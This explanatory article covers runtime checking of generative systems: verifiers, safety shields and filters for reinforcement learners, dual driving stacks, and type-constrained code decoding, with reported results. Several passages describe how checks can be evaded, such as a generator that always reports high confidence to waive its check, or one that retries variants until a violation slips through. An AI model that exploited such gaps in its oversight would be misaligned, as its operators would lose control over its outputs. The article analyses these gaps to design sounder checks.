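# Checking the outputs of generative systems against policies at runtime

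## Generators, policies and checks made while the system runs

A generative system produces something new each time it runs, such as a paragraph, a piece of code, a protein design, a path for a robot arm or a purchase on a customer's behalf. Some possible outputs would break rules that its operator has to follow. The operator can train the system to avoid anything doubtful, but it will then usually avoid many acceptable outputs too. Alternatively, the operator can restrict the system less and add a second component that checks each output against the rules before it takes effect. Engineers call this runtime checking, or runtime assurance. It predates today's AI. The flight controls of the Boeing 777, an airliner of the 1990s, use a version of it, for example. How much less cautious the system can be depends on how often the checker wrongly allows or blocks an output, and on what happens to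 the outputs it blocks.

A hospital painkiller pump has all the parts of a system that checks outputs at runtime. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to release a dose of morphine, which can kill in overdose. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the pump as a safety-critical device operated by a component that nobody could verify, the patient. The patient is the *generator*, the component that proposes outputs, and each button press proposes a dose. The *policy* is the set of requirements that an output must meet, here the limit a clinician has entered, such as one dose every ten minutes. The pump's control software is the *verifier*, which decides whether each dose meets the policy, so the patient doesn't need to be trained to hold back. The *fallback* is what the system does after a rejection, and here the pump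 gives no dose.

Policies can be formal rules, pages of written guidance or a numerical limit on risk. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, "policy" instead means the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. In terms of generators and verifiers, such a rule is a generator.

### Training, testing and checking

Training alters the generator's tendencies before anyone relies on it. Pre-release testing uses a sample to estimate how often those tendencies cause problems. A runtime check examines only the particular output that the generator is about to deliver, which training and pre-release testing do not examine. NVIDIA, a chip company that also sells driving software, makes a similar distinction for cars between design-time, validation-time and deployment-time guardrails.

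Self-driving cars illustrate why training and testing may not be enough. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the company's Alpamayo driving models, reports that an early version had 35% fewer close encounters in simulation. Training therefore helped, but 65 of every 100 close encounters remained. Testing is limited by the number of hours it requires. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues write that a self-driving car has to demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need more than eleven years to complete 10 million hours. Topan and colleagues therefore combine road tests with simulation and with monitoring of cars already sold.

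A runtime check does not remove the need for testing, since somebody still has to measure how often the verifier itself goes wrong.

### The verifier's errors

A *false acceptance* lets through an output that breaks the policy. A *false rejection*, also known as a false positive, blocks an output that meets it. A verifier that never makes a false acceptance is *sound*, but only with respect to the policy as stated. The pump may enforce its ten-minute limit perfectly and still harm a frail patient if the clinician should have set the limit to twenty. A patient in unusual pain may also go without a dose that would have done no harm. In that case the policy is too cautious, but the verifier has not made a false rejection, because the limit forbade the dose.

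Another of Sha's examples comes close to the ideal. Programmers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that they have proved correct. The fast program works through an interface that lets it move items in the list but not add, delete or change them. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the list is out of order, or the fast program runs out of time, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is provably correct no matter what program or person replaces the fast sorter. The checker is sound, and it is also *least restrictive* because it accepts every correctly sorted list that arrives in time.

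When a verifier may err, its designer usually sets the threshold so that it also blocks some outputs that are probably acceptable. These outputs make up the *safety margin*. *Conservatism* is the wider term for all the useful, permitted behaviour that a system gives up to stay safe, whether the generator avoids it or the verifier blocks it. In a chatbot, conservatism leads to *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that had a permissible answer. In a system that learns as it runs, it also limits *exploration*, in which the system tries outputs unlike those already known to be safe.

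Some of the margin is unavoidable when the verifier cannot see everything that matters. Take a car approaching a parked van. A child may or may not be standing behind the van, and the sensors return nearly the same picture either way. Passing at full speed is fine if the road is clear and unacceptable if the child is there. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a bound for any pair of situations like this. Write α for the highest chance the designer will accept that the verifier admits something unsafe when the child is there, β for the chance that it blocks the full-speed pass when the road is clear, and δ for the difference between the evidence in the two situations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then

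α + β + δ ≥ 1.

To prove this, suppose first that the child is there, so the verifier admits the full-speed pass with probability at most α. Changing the situation to a clear road can raise the probability of any decision by at most δ. The verifier therefore admits the pass on a clear road with probability at most α + δ, and otherwise blocks it. If δ is 0.1 and the designer requires α to be 0.01, the verifier has to block a harmless pass at least 89% of the time. Better sensors raise δ, which can let the verifier permit more harmless behaviour. Without them, the car can choose an action that is acceptable in both situations, such as passing slowly, or hand over to the fallback.

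### What a check buys the generator

Let v be the share of raw outputs that break the policy, and m the share of those violations that the verifier misses. The share of outputs that break the policy and still reach the user is v × m. An operator who will tolerate a share t can therefore accept a generator that errs at the rate

v = t / m.

Without a verifier, every violation gets through (m = 1), so the generator has to meet the target by itself. For example, suppose the target is 0.1%. An unchecked generator meets it only if it breaks the policy in at most 0.1% of its outputs. With a verifier that misses 5% of violations, the generator can break the policy in up to 2% of its outputs, twenty times as often, and still meet the target.

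Over 10,000 requests, the generator with the 2% rate produces 200 violations. The verifier stops 190 and lets 10 through, which meets the target. Suppose the verifier also has a false rejection rate of 1%, so it blocks 98 of the 9,800 outputs that met the policy. If a developer instead reaches the same 10 violations by training alone, and the resulting generator refuses 1,000 harmless requests, then about ten times as many harmless requests go unanswered as with the verifier.

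The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and the comparison depends on it. The verifier loses its advantage once its false rejection rate reaches about 10%. This advantage also shrinks if the 190 people whose outputs the verifier rightly stopped had asked for something that had a permissible answer. In that case the checked system fails up to 288 people, unless the fallback finds them the answer. A better generator barely changes the number of false rejections. If v falls from 2% to 0.2%, only one violation gets through, but the verifier still blocks about 100 good outputs, which now make up five in every six of its rejections.

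The formula's weak point is that it also assumes m stays fixed when the generator changes. Because m is the share of this particular generator's violations that the verifier misses, it can change even when the verifier doesn't. For example, suppose a verifier catches every familiar kind of violation but no unfamiliar ones, and 5% of the generator's violations are unfamiliar, so m is 5%. Developers then loosen the generator, and 40 of its 200 violations are unfamiliar. All 40 reach users, which is four times the target. Retrying can also raise m, because a generator that resubmits variants until one passes selects for violations the verifier misses. Developers who loosen a generator based on a measured m therefore need to measure it again afterwards.

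### Where a check can act, and what follows a rejection

Language models generate text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. A verifier can check each token as it appears and stop a bad output early, but half a sentence or half a line of code is often not enough to tell whether the whole output will comply. Checking the whole output gives the verifier more information, but the user has to wait for it to finish, and a rejection discards all of it.

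For a robot, or a software agent that sends email and spends money, the natural unit to check is the action, so the verifier examines each command before it is executed. Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a violation during a run by the sum of the risks at each step, plus any remaining risk from the design of the fallback. A hundred actions, each with a 0.1% risk of a violation, could add up to a risk of nearly 10%.

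A check can also assess an action's predicted effect instead of the action itself. Sha points out that in physical control, it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but we can still sometimes tell whether the resulting state would lie within the region where the machine remains stable. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow all others. This leaves more room for exploration than judging the command itself, because unusual commands with harmless results are allowed. However, it requires a reliable way to predict the results.

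When the verifier rejects an output, the system can refuse the request, as the pump does, or run the generator again. It can also correct the output, for example by reducing a commanded speed to the permitted maximum, or switch to a safer component, as the sorting system does with Bubble Sort. This choice affects how much harm a false rejection does. Wrongly rejecting a list causes only a short delay, but a patient wrongly refused a dose is left in pain. The 98 false rejections among 10,000 requests would matter much less if a second attempt answered most of them.

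### The Simplex architecture

The best-known ancestor of these designs is the Simplex architecture, which was developed so that new control software could be installed in a plant without stopping it. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the process, and decision logic switches to a simple, certified controller if the complex one is about to take the process out of safe bounds. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the design on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

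Sha, a co-author of that work, made the general case in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, sums it up as a way to have the features of a high-performance controller with the safety of a high-assurance one. According to Foo's slide summary of the article, which has the same title, spreading development effort over several versions of a program for redundancy can lower reliability as well as raise it, contrary to a common belief. The outcome depends on having a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions running.

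The Boeing 777's normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. According to Sha, the 777 under its normal controller should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. The system's caution therefore lies in the limits of the envelope rather than in the normal controller, and the aircraft loses any capability that the normal controller could have used safely outside those limits. A more capable secondary controller would widen the envelope.

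Crenshaw tried the architecture on a laboratory testbed of nine cars tracked by a camera. The cars had been colliding, partly because the vision software gave wrong locations. In trials of the revised system, the software identified cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, which other components could use to stop a car whose position was in doubt, though stopping is a harder fallback on a motorway than in a laboratory.

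Wan and colleagues treat Simplex as a special case and ask when a system can be shown to be safe without any assumptions about its generator. They require more of the verifier than the v × m calculation does. It must compute a whole set of admissible actions and bound the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. This bound holds for every generator, even a hostile one, so it does not depend on v. A poor generator only makes fallbacks more frequent, and its developers can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety case. The result holds only if nothing can bypass the verifier. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives the check whenever the generator reports high confidence, which a hostile generator would do every time.

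### Two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV uses the same pattern in passenger cars, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA, for which the company expected a US launch by the end of 2026. NVIDIA describes two complete driving software stacks running side by side. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, using learned models to turn sensor data into driving decisions. A classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. More recently, NVIDIA has called the in-car software the Alpamayo Stack and described it as reasoning AI with independent safeguards.

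The large, openly available Alpamayo models run in the cloud as teachers rather than in the car, and developers distil them into smaller models for the vehicle. The large models output a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation of the manoeuvre. Because the path is a set of points, a separate checker can test specific properties of it, such as the distance to another vehicle.

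At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the car switches between the stacks (TechInformed, 2026). He said that in "a circumstance that I'm not very confident in", a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to a simpler guardrail system. The AI stack is the generator, the evaluator is the verifier and the classical stack is the fallback, an arrangement close to the Simplex design of 1998. His remark doesn't make clear whose confidence counts. If it is the driving model's own, the design is close to the waiver that Wan and colleagues warn against, and the model would keep control when it is confidently wrong.

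The classical stack is also much larger than a proven sorting program. NVIDIA calls it a safety-certified perception and planning stack, but certification does not let a sensor see through the parked van. The t/m calculation needs the share of dangerous paths that the safeguards miss and the share of good paths that they override, and NVIDIA's descriptions do not include either figure.

In the CLA, the system operates at Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so a human driver supervises throughout and is the last fallback. *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the two companies are now also working towards Level 4, at which the car drives itself under set conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over. At that level, the classical stack would also have to catch the errors that the driver catches at Level 2. *Volvo, Mercedes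 And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter) reports that none of the European projects on NVIDIA's hardware, including Mercedes-Benz's, was running as a full commercial service in late October 2026.

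## Robots that learn behind a safety filter

Engineers finish both controllers of a Simplex design before they rely on either, but a robot that uses reinforcement learning keeps changing while it runs, learning to favour actions that earn more reward. Some of the actions it tries will be dangerous. Engineers often subtract reward for each accident, but then the robot has to have accidents to learn from them, and it may keep having them if the task's reward outweighs the penalty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a simulated grid with patches of lava, a learner with no verifier reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

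If a verifier filters every action, the learner might be able to ignore safety and learn only the task. Many researchers have assumed that filtering would make the learner worse at the task, since a learner that cannot try everything may miss the best behaviour. Computer scientists who build the verifier from a logical rule and a simplified model with finitely many states call it a *shield*. Control engineers, who usually work directly with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, call it a *safety filter*.

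### Building a shield from a rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The learner operates the valve and tries to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Under the policy, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as G, "at every moment", and X, "at the next moment". For example, G(level < 100) means the tank never fills up.

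A program turns the rules into a small state machine that records whether a run has broken them. The designer supplies a second state machine, a rough model of everything the water might do. Together they form a game with 602 positions, in which the environment chooses the flows and the learner chooses the valve setting. The program marks every position that breaks a rule. It then marks every position from which the environment could force the game into a marked one whatever the learner did, and repeats this step until it finds no more. From any position still unmarked, the learner has at least one action that leads only to unmarked positions. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

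The shield forbids opening the tank's valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away. A verifier that checked only the current level would act too late in both cases.

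This shield is sound and least restrictive, but only relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model and the run so far would make the action a real risk, whatever the learner did afterwards. But if the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow from a level that is safe in the model. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the rules, such as the heater, so it can be far smaller than a model of the whole task.

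Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield also works with a finished generator that has no information about the shield. If the generator submits a ranked list, the shield can interfere less by taking the highest-ranked safe action instead of an arbitrary one.

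When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide how the learner should score the action it proposed. The designer can penalize the proposal, which discourages the learner from repeating it, or credit it with the reward the replacement earned, which gives the learner no reason to stop. In both cases the learner may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by several of the method's originators, warn that a carelessly added post-posed shield can slow exploration and make it harder to learn which actions lead to which rewards. Preemptive shields avoid this, but they need a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of forbidden actions.

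### Shields that accept some risk

The water-tank shield treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model permits. For a drone in gusty wind, no useful action may pass such a test. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities, a *Markov decision process* or MDP. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the chance that an action leads to each next state. From it they compute each action's risk p, the probability of a violation if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

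δ × p ≤ p_min,

where p_min is the lowest risk among the available actions and δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot at a crossing can wait (1% collision risk), take a side corridor (2%) or take the main corridor (10%). If δ is 1, the robot may only wait. If δ is 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, so the robot may also take the side corridor. At 0.1 the shield allows all three actions, and at 0 it never blocks anything.

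The limit is relative, so it always leaves at least one action available, but it doesn't cap the risk itself. If three actions carried risks of 30%, 50% and 90%, a δ of 0.5 would allow the action with a 50% risk. If waiting carried no risk, any δ above zero would block every action that carried any risk. A designer can instead set an absolute cap and have the shield fall back on the safest available action when none is under the cap.

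Total risk can exceed an absolute cap over several steps, because the shield calculates the risk of each action as if all later behaviour will be safe. In an example from the review by Könighofer and colleagues, the policy allows a 10% chance of failure over four steps, and one action carries a 10% risk each time. Taking it once is within the policy, but the shield repeats the same calculation at every step without counting risks already taken. It therefore allows the action all four times, which brings the chance of failure to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked past risk could prevent this, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be more conservative.

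Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, learners won 4% of their 300 training games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither learner won a game, although the shielded learner's average score was much higher. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being slowly surrounded. The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute.

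### When filtering costs nothing

These learners did better with a shield than without one, but that does not show that they became as good as a safe learner could be. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can, under certain conditions. The safety policy in the paper is that the robot must never enter a given set of failure states, not even with a small probability.

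Avoiding failure states takes foresight, because a car heading for a wall two metres away at motorway speed can no longer avoid a crash. Oh and colleagues therefore define Ω*, the largest set of states from which the robot can stay out of failure for ever. An action is safe in a given state if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. Their *perfect filter* leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It is a sound, least-restrictive filter in the sense used for Sha's sorting checker.

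They then treat the filter as part of the world. In this *filtered environment*, a learner may propose anything, and it experiences the results of whatever the filter executes. The theorem has three parts:

- Safe learning: if training starts inside Ω*, the robot never leaves it, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however badly it has learned so far.
- Convergence: an algorithm that reliably settles on a solution in ordinary environments of this type also does so in the filtered one.
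- Optimality: if the learner comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the learner and filter together come within ε of the best reward that any always-safe generator could earn in the real one.

The filter makes learning safe. Convergence still holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The filter always handles the same action in the same state the same way, so the algorithm can treat it as part of the environment.

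Optimality is the surprising part, and an example helps. Suppose a car can brake, steer left or accelerate, and accelerating would lead to a crash. Braking is worth 3 points in the long run and steering left is worth 8. The filter replaces accelerating with braking, so proposing to accelerate also earns 3. The learner finds that its proposals are worth 3, 8 and 3, and it steers left. A learner that knew the rule would have compared only 3 and 8 and made the same choice. In general, every safe action can pass through the filter and no unsafe one can, so both learners choose among the same real actions. The best value from each state is therefore the same:

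V*_filtered(s) = V*_safe(s) for every state s in Ω*.

To extend this from one choice to a whole run, Oh and colleagues write the value of a state as the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The same equation applies to both learners, and it has only one solution because each further step into the future is discounted by a fixed factor.

The theorem assumes that the robot starts inside Ω*, because no filter can keep it safe once it is bound to fail. The convergence proofs require that the environment and the filter stay the same over time and that rewards be bounded. The algorithm must also still explore enough, since the theorem preserves only the guarantees the algorithm already had. The assumption of a perfect filter matters most, because the filter's soundness makes learning safe and its permissiveness gives optimality. The filter also needs the robot's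 true state, which real sensors may not provide.

The equality concerns the end of learning. The theorem says nothing about how long a filtered learner takes to get there.

### A simulated car behind two filters

Oh and colleagues could not build a perfect filter for their experiments because exact methods stop working beyond about six continuous dimensions, and their simulated car has at least 40 sensor readings. They used two approximations on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tests. In *Goal*, the car drives to a target inside a walled square and must not touch the wall or four pillars. In *Circle*, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall around it.

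Both filters rely on a fallback controller that has learned to avoid collisions. The *value-based* filter hands control to the fallback when a neural network's estimate of safety is too low. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car reaches a safe stop.

The comparison included two learners without filters. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that the filtered learners also used. Each violation ended its training episode, so it earned no further reward in that episode. The other unfiltered learner used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. Each method ran five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*.

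| | Violations in training | Reward on *Goal* | Reward on *Circle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None on either task | About equal to the value-based filter | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About equal to the rollout-based filter | Similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Most on *Circle*, second most on *Goal* | No higher than with a filter | Below the rollout-based filter |
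| CPO | Most on *Goal*, second most on *Circle* | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, and still below the rollout-based filter after longer training |

The rollout-based filter also made learning on *Circle* faster. Driving faster there brings the car closer to hitting the wall, so an unfiltered learner spends much of its training on runs that end in a crash. On *Goal*, where the direct route is often clear, the filter made less difference.

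The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test it exactly, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout-based filter blocks any action after which its fallback fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better fallback could have stopped it. The rewards suggest that the filter blocked few actions that mattered on these tasks. Its zero violations depend on a simulation that predicts the car's motion correctly, which is easier to build for a simulated car than for a real one.

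Much of the learning about safety had also taken place beforehand. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback for 2 million steps but counted violations only during the 100,000 or 150,000 steps of task training, so their counts leave out any crashes while the fallback was learning. A single filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same, so the up-front training is easier to justify for a robot with many jobs than for a robot with one.

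### What a filter can still cost

The theorem compares a filtered learner with the best generator that never fails, so it does not count the reward lost because of the policy itself. In a demonstration from the review by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package among buildings while the wind sometimes pushed it off course. With a shield that allowed no risk, it learned to fly the long way round and ended with a lower reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. With these shields, the drone learned faster and got a higher reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield may have worked perfectly, because the lost reward came from a policy that forbade small risks.

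If the filter is stricter than the policy, the same proof shows only that the learner becomes as good as possible within the smaller set of actions that the filter allows. The filter can block many safe actions without worsening the final result, as long as none of them belongs to the best behaviour. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes a shield that is designed to also block safe actions that cannot lead to the best result, so that the learner spends less time on them. However, the designer has to identify some of those actions in advance, and a mistake could remove the best behaviour.

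Overrides can also make a robot move badly. Earlier studies of control systems found that a generator designed without regard to its filter may keep attempting the same unsafe action. The filter overrides each attempt, and the robot jerks back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. To prevent this, Oh and colleagues keep the filter on during training so that the generator can learn from the overrides. In the car example, proposing to accelerate earned only the 3 points for braking, so training favored steering instead. However, the generator learns to avoid only those overrides that reduce its reward, so if passengers mind the jerking, the designer has to include their comfort in the reward.

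### Learners that rely on their shield

A learner that never experiences an accident may never learn what causes one. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues measured this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or make its rival crash. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn at the next crossing, so it doesn't need the long advance computation that Jansen and colleagues needed for PAC-MAN.

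The researchers trained one learner without a shield and one with an ordinary shield. They also trained two with "informed" shields, which subtracted 100 points for every action they blocked. Each learner then played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with a strict shield that blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of collision, unless every action exceeded that limit. These are the wins for learners whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the rival snake:

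| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four learners did about equally well, and the small differences could be due to chance. None lost a game to a collision. Without the shield, the learner that had trained behind an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained unprotected. Penalties for blocked actions made up less than half of that difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from because they fall on actions that might lead to a crash some moves later, whereas an unprotected learner is penalised for the crash itself.

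Training behind a shield tends to raise the share of proposals that break the policy, which is v in the v × m calculation. A sound shield still stops all of these proposals, but if the shield misses some, as the value-based filter did, more violations get through. If the shield fails completely, the generator is also less able to act safely on its own. Designers can limit the generator's dependence on the shield by doing part of the training without it, in a simulator where crashes do little harm.

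The Snake results also show that a shield can be too strict. In a version that mainly rewarded eating apples, a learner whose informed shield had a 1% limit scored slightly lower in training than one whose shield had a 50% limit. The stricter shield kept the learner away from any apple that involved a slight risk of collision, and the rival sometimes finished first.

### Shields learned from data

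All these shields start from a trusted model or simulator. For a new robot in an unfamiliar place, the probabilities may have to come from the robot's own experience, and several papers from 2026 deal with this case. A learned shield can be wrong because it is based on too little data. If an action has led to no accidents in ten trials, its true risk could still be 10% or more. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields built on single best estimates of such probabilities can violate safety. Its method allows for a range of possible probabilities, and the resulting shield is safe in the true environment with high confidence, during and after learning. As data accumulate and the range narrows, the shield becomes less restrictive and the learner can approach the best reward.

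In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the robot uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe region and a separate batch to certify it before the shield uses it. Certifying the region with the same data used to propose it would make it look safer than it is.

This caution limits the reward learners earn when data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learners that receive a fixed set of past records and cannot explore. With small datasets, shielded learners did better than unshielded ones both on average and in their worst runs, but they settled on conservative behaviour that earned a reward just above zero.

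A robot that can explore could collect the missing data, but its shield may block the actions it needs to try. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, under a policy that allows 20%. A *robust* shield uses the highest estimate, 30%, and blocks the action. The robot then never tries it, so the estimate never improves, even if the true risk is 10%. An *optimistic* shield uses the lowest estimate, 10%, and allows the action, so the robot can learn the true risk but may exceed the 20% limit while doing so.

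Brorholt and colleagues let the learner ignore the shield on a random 5% of its steps and recomputed the shield every 1,000 training episodes. When they restricted those steps to permitted actions too, the learner stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones. With exploration outside the shield, the strict guarantee of safe learning in Oh and colleagues' theorem no longer holds. Changing the shield during training also breaks the assumption that the filter is fixed. In three environments, reward fell temporarily after updates because the learner in effect faced a new environment.

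In one of their environments, an agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 on average, but 99.2% of its final runs were unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of runs were unsafe. With a robust shield learned from data, it earned 8.27 and 3.9% were unsafe. The learned shield was about as safe as the one computed from the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward because the learned shield was more conservative. Better data could remove that extra conservatism, whereas most of the drop from 30.35 to 19.86 was necessary to keep the agent out of the well.

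In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, some robust shields led to less safe behaviour than optimistic ones, despite being more cautious. The learner had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so it had good data on that route and the estimated risk was low. Safer routes that it had hardly tried looked worse because their risks were uncertain, so the robust shield kept the learner on the route it knew.

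## Code checked token by token as it is written

A program must follow its language's rules exactly, and one misplaced bracket can stop it from running. Language models write programs one token at a time, so a verifier can treat each token as an action and block any that would make a valid program impossible, much as a shield blocks a robot's unsafe moves. This is called *constrained decoding*. But most language models have not trained with the verifier, so they haven't learned to adapt to it as a shielded robot can.

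Before choosing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The verifier sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, called *masking*, and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. The system draws the next token from the remaining ones. The simplest alternative is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes whole outputs and the system discards the invalid ones. If only one output in a thousand is valid, rejection sampling takes about a thousand attempts per valid output.

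### Masking with a grammar

A *grammar* is a set of rules for building every valid string in a language. For example, a grammar for simple sums might define a sum as either a digit, or a digit followed by a plus sign and another sum. At the start, the verifier allows only a digit. After "3" it allows a plus sign or the end of the output. After "3+" it allows only a digit, so the model cannot stop there.

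An *incremental parser* reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the method and notes that it works with any model that generates token by token, if the system has access to the model's token probabilities. Services such as OpenAI's did not give customers that access at the time.

With a grammar this simple, the verifier is sound, and it blocks a token only if no valid ending would remain. But the guarantee covers only outputs that finish. A model could keep adding digits until it hit its length limit, leaving an incomplete output such as "3+4+".

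### From grammar to types

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) studied code that language models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with rules about types. Every value has a type, such as number or string (a piece of text), and each operation accepts only certain types. A program called a compiler checks the code's grammar and types before it runs. On average, 6% of the compiler errors in the models' code were grammatical, and the other 94% broke type rules.

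In one of their examples, a program contains a number called `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs a string, so closing the bracket here would be grammatical but would break the type rules. The model can still make the code valid by adding `.toString()`, which would turn the number into a string. An ordinary compiler can't help at this point because it checks whether a program is valid as it stands, and almost no half-written program is. The verifier has to work out whether some ending would make the program valid.

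Mündler and colleagues' verifier records the names declared so far, their types and the type that the surrounding code needs. It then searches a graph in which each type is a point and each operation is an arrow from one type to another. From "number", the arrow `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". Since this path exists, the verifier allows the model to continue with `.toString` when the code needs a string. The model still chooses among the permitted continuations by its own probabilities. CodeLlama 34B passed a number to `parseInt` unchanged without the check, but added `.toString()` with it.

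The graph can be infinite, so the search skips very complicated types. This can cause false rejections but not false acceptances, because the verifier allows a token only after it has found a path.

Speed is another difficulty. When Mündler and colleagues checked every token in the vocabulary at every step, every task ran past a five-minute limit. They instead drew one token, checked it, and drew another only if it failed. With their smallest model, the first token passed 99.4% of the time. Checking this way added 39% to the typical running time on one set of tasks and 52% on another.

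Those sets were HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming tasks with tests for each answer. The six models had between 2 billion and 34 billion parameters. When they wrote programs from a description, the type check reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have reduced it by 9% and 5%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only about 3.5% on average. When the models repaired programs that did not compile, the type check raised the number of correct repairs by 37%.

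### A checker stricter than the language

The verifier covered only part of TypeScript. It had about 11,000 lines of code, while the official compiler has more than 427,000. To estimate what a complete verifier would achieve, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the verifier only to regenerate the rest. The results therefore exclude the verifier's false rejections of good programs.

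In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same verifier to every program from the same six models. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed their tests in each study. Biagiola and colleagues' results are from their least random setting.

| Model | Mündler and colleagues: no check | Check on failures only | Biagiola and colleagues: no check | Check on every program |
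|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

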